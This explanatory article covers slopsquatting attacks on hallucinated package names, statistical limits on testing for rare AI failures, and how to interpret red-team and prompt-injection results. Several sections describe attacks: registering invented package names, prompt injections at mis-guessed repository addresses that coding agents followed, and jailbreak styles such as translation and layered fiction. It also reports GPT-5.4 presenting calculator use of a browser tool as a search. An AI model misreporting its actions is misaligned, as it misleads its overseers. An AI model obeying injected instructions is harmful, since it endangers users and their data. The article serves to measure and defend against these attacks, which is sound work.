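Attackers who try to beat a Go program or jailbreak a chatbot have to send it moves or requests. Other errors occur when ordinary users go about their work, and an attacker who can predict such an error can prepare for it and wait for it to happen.

The best-studied example comes from programming. Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of software that they install from public registries. The two largest are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Many programmers now ask a language model which packages to use, and the model sometimes recommends one that doesn't exist. Researchers call this a *package hallucination*.

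### From a wrong name to an infected computer

A programmer who tries to install a nonexistent package normally gets an error message and loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews new users' uploads.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker asks a model programming questions, notes which of the recommended packages don't exist, and publishes harmful software under one of those names. Later, a programmer who has had no contact with the attacker asks a similar question and gets the same wrong name. The installation now works, and the harmful code runs on the programmer's computer.

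This is called *slopsquatting*, after typosquatting, an older trick that relies on people mistyping a package's name. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls that Seth Larson suggested the word while the two were discussing registries' records of failed requests. Those records would show which nonexistent packages people were trying to install, and so which names an attacker would most want to register.

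An early test suggested that people would install such packages. According to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended "huggingface-cli", a slightly wrong name for a real tool. He published a harmless package under that name, and it got 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads, so it is unclear how many people the package reached.

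The victims' questions come from normal use, so the attacker doesn't make the model err more often, and the ordinary error rate still fairly measures how often the error occurs. But each error can now do far more harm. A developer who had estimated the harm by considering only accidents would have counted just the lost minutes.

### Why predictability matters more than frequency

Let q(s) be the share of a model's package recommendations that give the nonexistent name s. Then

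rate of invented names = sum of q(s) over all nonexistent names,

share that an attacker can exploit = sum of q(s) over the names the attacker has registered.

The overall rate is therefore only an upper limit on what an attacker can exploit. Two hypothetical models show how far apart the two figures can be:

| | Model with scattered errors | Model with one repeated error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package recommendations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
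| Invented names among them | 50,000 (5%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Different invented names | 50,000 | 1 |
| Recommendations an attacker can exploit by registering one name | at most 1 | 1,000 |

The second model makes 50 times fewer errors but is far more useful to an attacker.

Real models fall between the two. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Nonexistent packages made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. They counted 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

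They then asked 500 of the questions that had produced an invented name ten more times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%. An attacker can repeat questions in the same way to find which names recur, and ignore those that don't.

Making a model's answers less random does little to help. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that always choosing the most probable next word reduced the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 19.3%. The remaining errors also become easier to predict, because a model without randomness always gives the same answer to the same question.

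Repeating a question word for word probably makes the errors look more predictable than they are, since victims will phrase their questions differently. A better test is whether the same names come up across many different questions.

### Names that five models share

In April 2026, Churilov put the questions from the 2024 study to five newer models, once each, and collected 199,840 answers. For version 4 of his paper, published in November 2026, he checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model named them. These figures replace earlier ones that were too high, partly because they counted some correct Python code as wrong when the name used in the code differed from the name of the package.

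The newer models therefore did about as well as the commercial models of 2024. The only open model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the four commercial models. But the eight models in the other 2026 study averaged 24.7%, which suggests that some smaller models still do badly.

These rates also depend heavily on the questions. All five models made fewer errors on questions from a programmers' forum than on questions a language model had written from package descriptions. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave modern coding models realistic tasks and found almost no invented packages (*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*). The error rate in everyday work may be much lower than Churilov's percentages.

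All five of Churilov's models produced the same 104 invented names. These are about 5% of the 2,282 different invented names he found, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42%. On average, each shared name came up 26 times, about once in 7,700 answers. One programmer would hardly ever see a particular name, but in a million similar questions it would come up about 130 times, giving whoever had registered it about 130 chances of an installation. Registering a name is free, and Churilov's whole experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees.

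An attacker can't register all 104 names. Four are in a part of npm that belongs to another organisation, and PyPI blocks some names, including those too similar to existing ones. PyPI's rules blocked more than half of the PyPI names on an earlier, longer list. Churilov has not re-estimated how many of the current names are available.

He suggests that models share these errors because they were trained on the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name, or because they apply naming conventions too widely. If so, other companies' models would still produce the same names after one company retrained its own.

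Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that the problem extends beyond packages. They tested AI agents that download software projects when a user gives only the project's name. For recently popular projects, models usually guessed the wrong owner, and different models often made the same wrong guess. The researchers placed prompt injections at the wrongly guessed addresses. Coding assistants fetched and followed them in 20% to 65% of trials, with 20 trials for each combination of assistant and attack. Because an agent can download and run software by itself, a person may never have a chance to notice the wrong name.

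### Have attackers used these names?

Churilov accidentally published his list of shared names a day after privately sending it to PyPI and a security company, and the list stayed public for about six months. He then compared these names with the other invented names, which nobody had published. By November, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group.

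Publishing the list therefore had no detectable effect. But the comparison was too small to reliably detect anything except a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Perhaps few attackers saw the list, since one of the public copies had only 20 downloads. An attacker who wanted such a list could also make one with modest resources.

Of the 25 registered packages, one contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from taking them, so the 1% is not a rate of attacks.

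He also found that the models recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Attackers have therefore used some of the names that models produce, but they may not have got them from a model, because a model's wrong name can also be one that a person might type by mistake.

*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links AI hallucinations to a campaign in which attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages with plausible names in 48 hours. The same doubt applies here, because plausible names could fool people as well as models. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of slopsquatting, but it does show that an attacker can register hundreds of names quickly.

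### Why checking the registry fails

The usual advice, to check that a package exists before installing it, does not help once an attacker has registered the mistaken name, because the package then exists. If nobody has registered the name, the check catches the mistake, but the installation would have failed anyway.

Many wrong recommendations are for packages that already exist, so checking that a package exists does not catch them. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models on 300 requests, about a third of them designed to cause errors. Their detector flagged 179 recommendations, half of them for packages that existed on PyPI.

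Those packages are not necessarily malicious. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names from the study and found that all four existed. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. It is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The programmer would have wanted "tabula-py".

Detectors can look for other warning signs, such as a very new package or one with no named author. Hillah and colleagues used signs like these to flag two packages that had passed the existence check, though they don't claim that either is malicious. Raj and Sahu's detector relied mostly on the number of people maintaining a package and whether it linked to a project page on GitHub. These signals may expose a careless attacker, but many of them can be faked. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations*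 that attackers can write convincing documentation and set up a legitimate-looking project page.

### Restricting or retraining the model

Other remedies try to stop the model from producing the wrong name. Spracklen and colleagues (2024) tried adding the names of relevant real packages to each question, asking the model to check its own answer, and retraining it on answers without invented names. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer kind of retraining, and *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricted the names that a model could write. The table gives results for small DeepSeek coding models. The starting rates differ partly because the studies used different test questions.

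| Remedy | Invented names before | Invented names after | Side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding real package names to the question | 16.1% | 12.2% | not reported |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 16.1% | 13.0% | not reported |
| Retraining on correct answers (2024) | 16.1% | 2.7% | coding score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% |
| Newer retraining (2026) | 21.2% | 2.6% | average coding score rose from 67.0% to 68.6% |
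| Restricting names to a list | 11.6% | 0% | 0.05 to 0.3 seconds more per answer |

The restriction applies while the model is writing an installation command. A language model writes a piece of a word at a time, choosing each piece from many possible ones. Liu and colleagues' program removes every piece that cannot lead to a name on an approved list, so the model cannot complete an invented name.

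The zero in the table means only that every name was on the list. If the list is a current copy of PyPI, an attacker's package will be on it too. An older copy excludes packages attackers have registered since, but it also excludes new legitimate ones. A list of packages people have reviewed is safer, but somebody has to keep it up to date. Even then, the model may choose the wrong package from the list.

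The newer retraining method has the model answer programming questions and checks the packages it names against PyPI. Training then makes the real names more probable and the invented ones less so. The method also rewords the questions during training so that the model doesn't just learn to avoid errors on particular wordings. The results are promising, but the test consisted of 40 rewordings of the 20 questions used in training. On a larger model, the error rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, and the average coding score fell by about 4 percentage points.

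This method relies on PyPI to decide which names are real. If an attacker registered an invented name before the method checks it, the method would treat the name as correct and train the model to recommend it more often. Churilov found that people registered about 1% of invented names within six months, which suggests that this would seldom happen by chance, but an attacker could do it deliberately.

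A lower overall rate also doesn't show that the most predictable names are gone. If retraining reduced a model's rate from 5% to 1%, the remaining 1% could consist of the few names that recur most often. Churilov recommends that researchers also report which invented names several models share.

Registries can use such a list too. npm already uses harmless placeholders to hold 13 of the names that once hosted malware. If the registries blocked all 104 shared names, attackers could no longer exploit 42% of the invented mentions in Churilov's test, even if no company changed its model.

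## What tests can show about very rare errors

A developer can measure how often a model invents package names by asking it a few thousand questions and counting the invented names, because they make up a few percent of the total. Much rarer errors may not appear in a test. Even a test without failures gives some information about the error rate, which a short calculation can quantify.

### The rule of three

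Suppose a system fails on a share p of ordinary inputs, and a tester tries n inputs drawn independently from ordinary use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the tester sees none, a high value of p is hard to believe, because it would have made a clean result unlikely. By convention, testers rule out every p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

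(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to support | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
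| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 tests to support a rate of 1 in 10,000. The system also has to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. If it fails on average once in 10,000 uses, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance is 74%.

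Measuring a failure rate takes far more tests than putting an upper limit on it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. By the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

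### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that a program meets such a target. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers running continuously.

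They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, all three will fail together only once in a billion. But nobody can confirm that they fail independently without testing for joint failures that are just as rare, and experiments had found that separately written programs do share errors. Language models from different companies share errors too. For example, all five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same package names.

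Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ and then sees t hours without a failure. With a flat prior, the observer's beliefs about λ have density t·e^(−λt), and the chance of another t hours without a failure is

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2.

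A thousand hours of testing without a failure justify only even odds that the system will run for another thousand without one. Anyone who claims it will run for a billion hours without failure must rely mostly on other evidence, such as mathematical proof or the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was strong enough.

### The bound covers only the inputs that testers sampled

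Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system faces in use its operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the reliability of language models relative to it. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the profile used in testing, and an attacker's inputs follow a different distribution.

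How much of the bound survives depends on how different the attacker's inputs are. If no input is more than M times as likely to come from the attacker as from ordinary users, then

error rate on the attacker's inputs ≤ M × ordinary error rate.

Suppose the photo-sharing site's filter has passed 30,000 random tests, which supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 on its ordinary error rate. For a group of users who upload certain pictures up to 20 times as often as usual, the limit becomes 1 in 500. For someone who keeps uploading one particular file, the factor M is 1 divided by the chance that an ordinary upload is that file. If that chance is one in a trillion, the limit is 100 million, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. More random testing will hardly help, since the site would need more than 3 trillion clean tests to get the limit below 1.

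Testing can mislead even without an attacker if the test conditions differ from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes random testing based on real conversations with an older model. A new model writes the next reply, and OpenAI counts 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The testing used about 1.3 million conversations, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI says red-teaming is still necessary for these.

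*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports some much larger errors. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. The rule of three doesn't account for this kind of error, because it covers only chance variation in sampling.

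### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared random testing with a learned search on two kinds of agent that had learned by trial and error in simulation. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a human-like body standing and failed if it fell.

The search uses failures from early in training, when an agent fails much more often. The researchers recorded which starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose, had made earlier versions fail. They trained a second network on these records to predict failures. They then drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until it failed. Most of the effort goes into running the agent, and the predictor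 lets the tester skip nearly all the harmless cases.

| Method | Runs to find one failure, driving | Runs to find one failure, standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying conditions that caused failures in training | no better than random | 10,000 |
| Learned search | 5 | 33 |

The figures are medians over five agents of each kind. For the standing agent, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The learned search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would have needed about 330,000 runs, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure. A developer who ran a shorter test would very likely have concluded that the agent never fell.

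A search like this finds failures but does not directly show how often they happen, because it deliberately favours hard cases. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = (chance of the condition in ordinary use) / (chance of the condition in the search).

The average of these weights over all runs, counting zero for each run without a failure, estimates the ordinary failure rate. For example, suppose 1% of starting poses are awkward, and the tester starts half of 1,000 runs from awkward poses. Each failure from an awkward pose has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the agent falls five times, always from awkward poses, the estimate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 runs would probably have found no failures.

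Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 runs and random testing 11,000. For standing, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. Estimating the standing agent's failure rate took hundreds of times as many runs as finding one failure. A search can stop at the first failure, but a good estimate has to cover all the common ways of failing. If the finished agent fails in ways that earlier versions did not, the predictor may miss them, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

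The search is also limited to starting conditions that could occur in ordinary use. It finds accidents sooner than random testing, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can create new conditions, for instance by pushing the standing body.

Kim and colleagues used a similar method on language models. They gave three models school maths problems in which the names and numbers could vary, and learned which values tended to cause mistakes. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the mistakes by the open model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. Concentrating on such values let them measure failure rates with up to 156 times fewer samples than random testing would need. An attacker who knew about the 2/7 could also use it to cause mistakes more often.

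### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Developers may also want to predict how a model will behave when it gets far more queries than they can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this using each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows a given unwanted behaviour. This probability may be 1 in 10,000 even for a query that has produced only refusals, so it can be used to assess risk even when the test records no failures.

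The method has four steps:

1. Sample some queries, say 900, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Keep the ten largest. The largest of the 900 is roughly the level that 1 query in 900 reaches, the second largest the level that 2 in 900 reach, and so on.
3. Convert each of the ten into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line: ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.
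4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 90,000, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries.

The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line straight far out in the tail.

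The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries goes up tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the trend suggests that the next 100,000 queries would include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries.

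The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was still about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the other forecasts must often have been off by a factor of 1,000 or more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

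Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a program can compute that in a single step. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that attackers do not adapt their queries to the model. Earlier forecasts of attack success, such as those by Feng and colleagues, extrapolate to more attempts at each goal, while these extrapolate to more different queries. Neither kind covers an attacker who learns from previous attempts. An attacker who uses a tree search, for example, no longer draws from the distribution behind the straight line, and may reach the 1-in-60 query long before the 100,000th attempt.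 Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may adapt, and leave that case to later work.

### Cheaper estimates for a single query

Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it on a closed commercial model.

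In one test, a separate model reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. The rewordings were not designed to get round refusals. For one request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but 19% for the worst rewording. A very low figure for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to a slightly different one.

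The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the same program generated all the rewordings and the researchers split them at random, so wordings of the same request could appear in both parts.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs so rare that ordinary testing would almost never produce one. They fed random text to very small language models and asked how often a model would produce a particular next token, a word or piece of a word. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Their methods had to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

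One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the model choose the token. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such input. Its main version records the model's internal values on random inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

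Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments, and both approaches did better than random sampling. But importance sampling fails when its search can't find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

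In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that search-based methods often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they never find a triggering input. The method that combines artificial records tends to overestimate. Their own method was usually the most accurate when they penalised both kinds of error about equally, but the method that overestimates could score better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. A developer worried about attackers would probably prefer the method that overestimates, since a false zero could justify releasing an unsafe system.

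Other researchers have studied longer outputs instead of single tokens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the input fixed, retrain a copy of the model to make the rare output more common, and then weight the samples to correct for the change. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computation used for retraining. After retraining, 128 samples gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. They report that the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes small random changes to outputs and keeps promising ones, found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues' largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters, so their results may not hold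 for leading commercial models.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by looking only at their answers. They measured how often a prompt causes an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power. Their method, which needed as few as 200 answers, approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if 10% of prompts give answers above one length, and 10% of those give answers above a greater length, six such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in a million. At each stage, the program creates new prompts by making small changes to those that have produced the longest answers so far.

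Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by using a program to convert random numbers into tokens, and the estimated risk changed substantially when they used a different program. They say their probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and should not be read as failure rates in real use.

In principle, a tester could deal with unforeseen inputs by choosing a distribution wide enough to include them all. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting a model that behaves well in testing and badly after release. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and its chance of failure under that distribution is smaller than the probability of the least likely input, then no input can make it fail. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token prompts. If all are equally likely, the tester would have to show that the chance of failure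 is below 1 in 10^470 to rule out every failure. Researchers have so far checked their estimates only down to about 1 in 10^9.

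## What red-team results measure and how to report them

Red-teaming shows what particular people or programs find when they search for a system's failures, which random testing can't show. If 3% of the testers' attempts on a chatbot succeed, that rate depends on the testers as well as the chatbot. Testers with different goals, more skill, better feedback or more attempts could have got a different rate. The same testers could also have got a different rate if the chatbot had had other safeguards, or if someone else had judged what counts as a success.

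### The same models on different tests

Developers of leading models usually publish their red-team results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test with 1,130 prompt injections. Each is meant to make an AI agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. People wrote them for a competition run by Gray Swan, the company behind the Opus 4.5 test, and the testers kept those that worked on many models.

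| Model | Success rate within 1 attempt | Success rate within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than with fifteen on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards. It tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so safeguards can't explain Opus 5's lower rate. But nobody wrote or adapted these attacks specifically for Opus 5. The low rate shows that it resists attacks that worked on other models, which is easier than resisting an attacker who studies it.

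OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other company's card gives 20.0% for Sol, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5. The choice of attacks probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because the rate for Opus 5 would be only about 2.7% if the larger set raised it in the same proportion as Sol's.

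A different attacker can even reverse the order of the models. OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, a program it trained to attack them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's success rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's card has results for the same three:

| Model | GPT-Red, share of attempts that succeeded | Gray Swan attacks, success rate within 15 attempts |
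| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the hardest of the three models for GPT-Red to attack and the easiest for Gray Swan. The rankings may differ partly because one column counts single attempts and the other counts goals achieved within fifteen attempts. They probably also differ because OpenAI had trained the GPT-5.6 models against GPT-Red.

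The results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that practice matters. GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra, a factor of 18, while the rate for Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of about 3. For its test of fixed jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker program that had supplied no training data, which makes those prompts a better check on whether the training generalises.

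Results also vary with the task. Anthropic tested four of its models on coding and web browsing as well as on the Gray Swan attacks. In the coding test, a program called Shade, which had learned by attacking earlier models, got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In the browser test, professional red-teamers got ten attempts at each of 129. These are the results without added safeguards, with the models reasoning at length before they acted:

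| Model | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios with a success | Browser scenarios with a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four on the Gray Swan attacks and best on both of the other tests. Someone choosing an agent for web browsing would learn little from the first column. VentureBeat advises companies to look up the rate for the kind of work their agent does, and to treat the agent as untested if the developer hasn't published one.

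### Failures concentrated in one scenario

Anthropic also ran Shade against agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios did, so the 0.54% average is not a good estimate of the success rate in any single scenario.

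The share of scenarios with a success, 1 in 14, is also uncertain because 14 is so few. If the scenarios were a random sample of the agent's possible tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 0.2% to 34%. The testers would need more scenarios to narrow that range, since making 2,000 attempts at each scenario instead of 200 would do little.

### Three correct figures for one browser agent

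Red-teamers succeeded in 31.5% of their attempts against Opus 4.8 when it browsed the web without added safeguards. With safeguards on, the rate was 0.5%, according to VentureBeat, which quotes the card Anthropic published with the model in May 2026. The later card for Opus 5 reports a retest of Opus 4.8 with what Anthropic calls its strongest safeguards, in which one of 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.08%).

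These strongest safeguards, called auto mode, check what the agent reads for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions before the agent takes them. All three figures can be correct, and which one applies to a customer depends on the product. VentureBeat warns that the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that companies building on the bare model get none of these safeguards.

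None of the three numbers is the chance that an ordinary web page will take over the agent. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, and skilled people wrote the attacks. Anthropic describes this threat model in its card as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and risk detection each time they try.

The safeguards might also do worse against an attacker who had prepared for them. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both checks independently, but does not say whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode. A stronger test would use attacks adapted to auto mode, which is how Nasr and colleagues tested other filters.

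### Who decides that an attack worked

In Anthropic's browser test, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction. Deciding whether a chatbot has given someone useful help with a crime is harder. Researchers usually leave this to an automated judge, and the choice of judge can affect the result more than the choice of attack.

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and compared three judges. The first looked for standard refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

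| Jailbreak method | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight methods according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. The researchers read 50 of the final answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, so the first judge counts it as a successful attack even though it gives no help with the request.

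The classifier was more lenient than the language model on translation but much stricter on fiction. Nguyen and colleagues could not say how often each judge was wrong because they had no reliable human verdicts on individual answers.

People can also disagree about what counts as a success. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Publishing a definition of a jailbreak before the launch would have made the disagreement easier to settle.

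### How a judge's mistakes add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K harmless answers is

1 − (1 − f)^K.

This is the formula for repeated attempts again, except that the judge now produces the "successes". If the model never gives a harmful answer at all, the test will still report these success rates:

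| Attempts per goal | Judge wrong on 1% of harmless answers | Judge wrong on 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

Nguyen and colleagues use 50 attempts and a 1% error rate as an illustration. In practice, a judge's mistakes probably cluster on certain goals, which would make the totals lower. But a judge that is accurate enough for a test with one attempt per goal can be far too inaccurate for a test with 200 attempts per goal.

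Their repeated plain requests to Llama 2 may show this effect. The language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while the other two judges found one for 80% and 100%. One of the researchers read the answers and, without formal criteria, estimated the share at about 42%.

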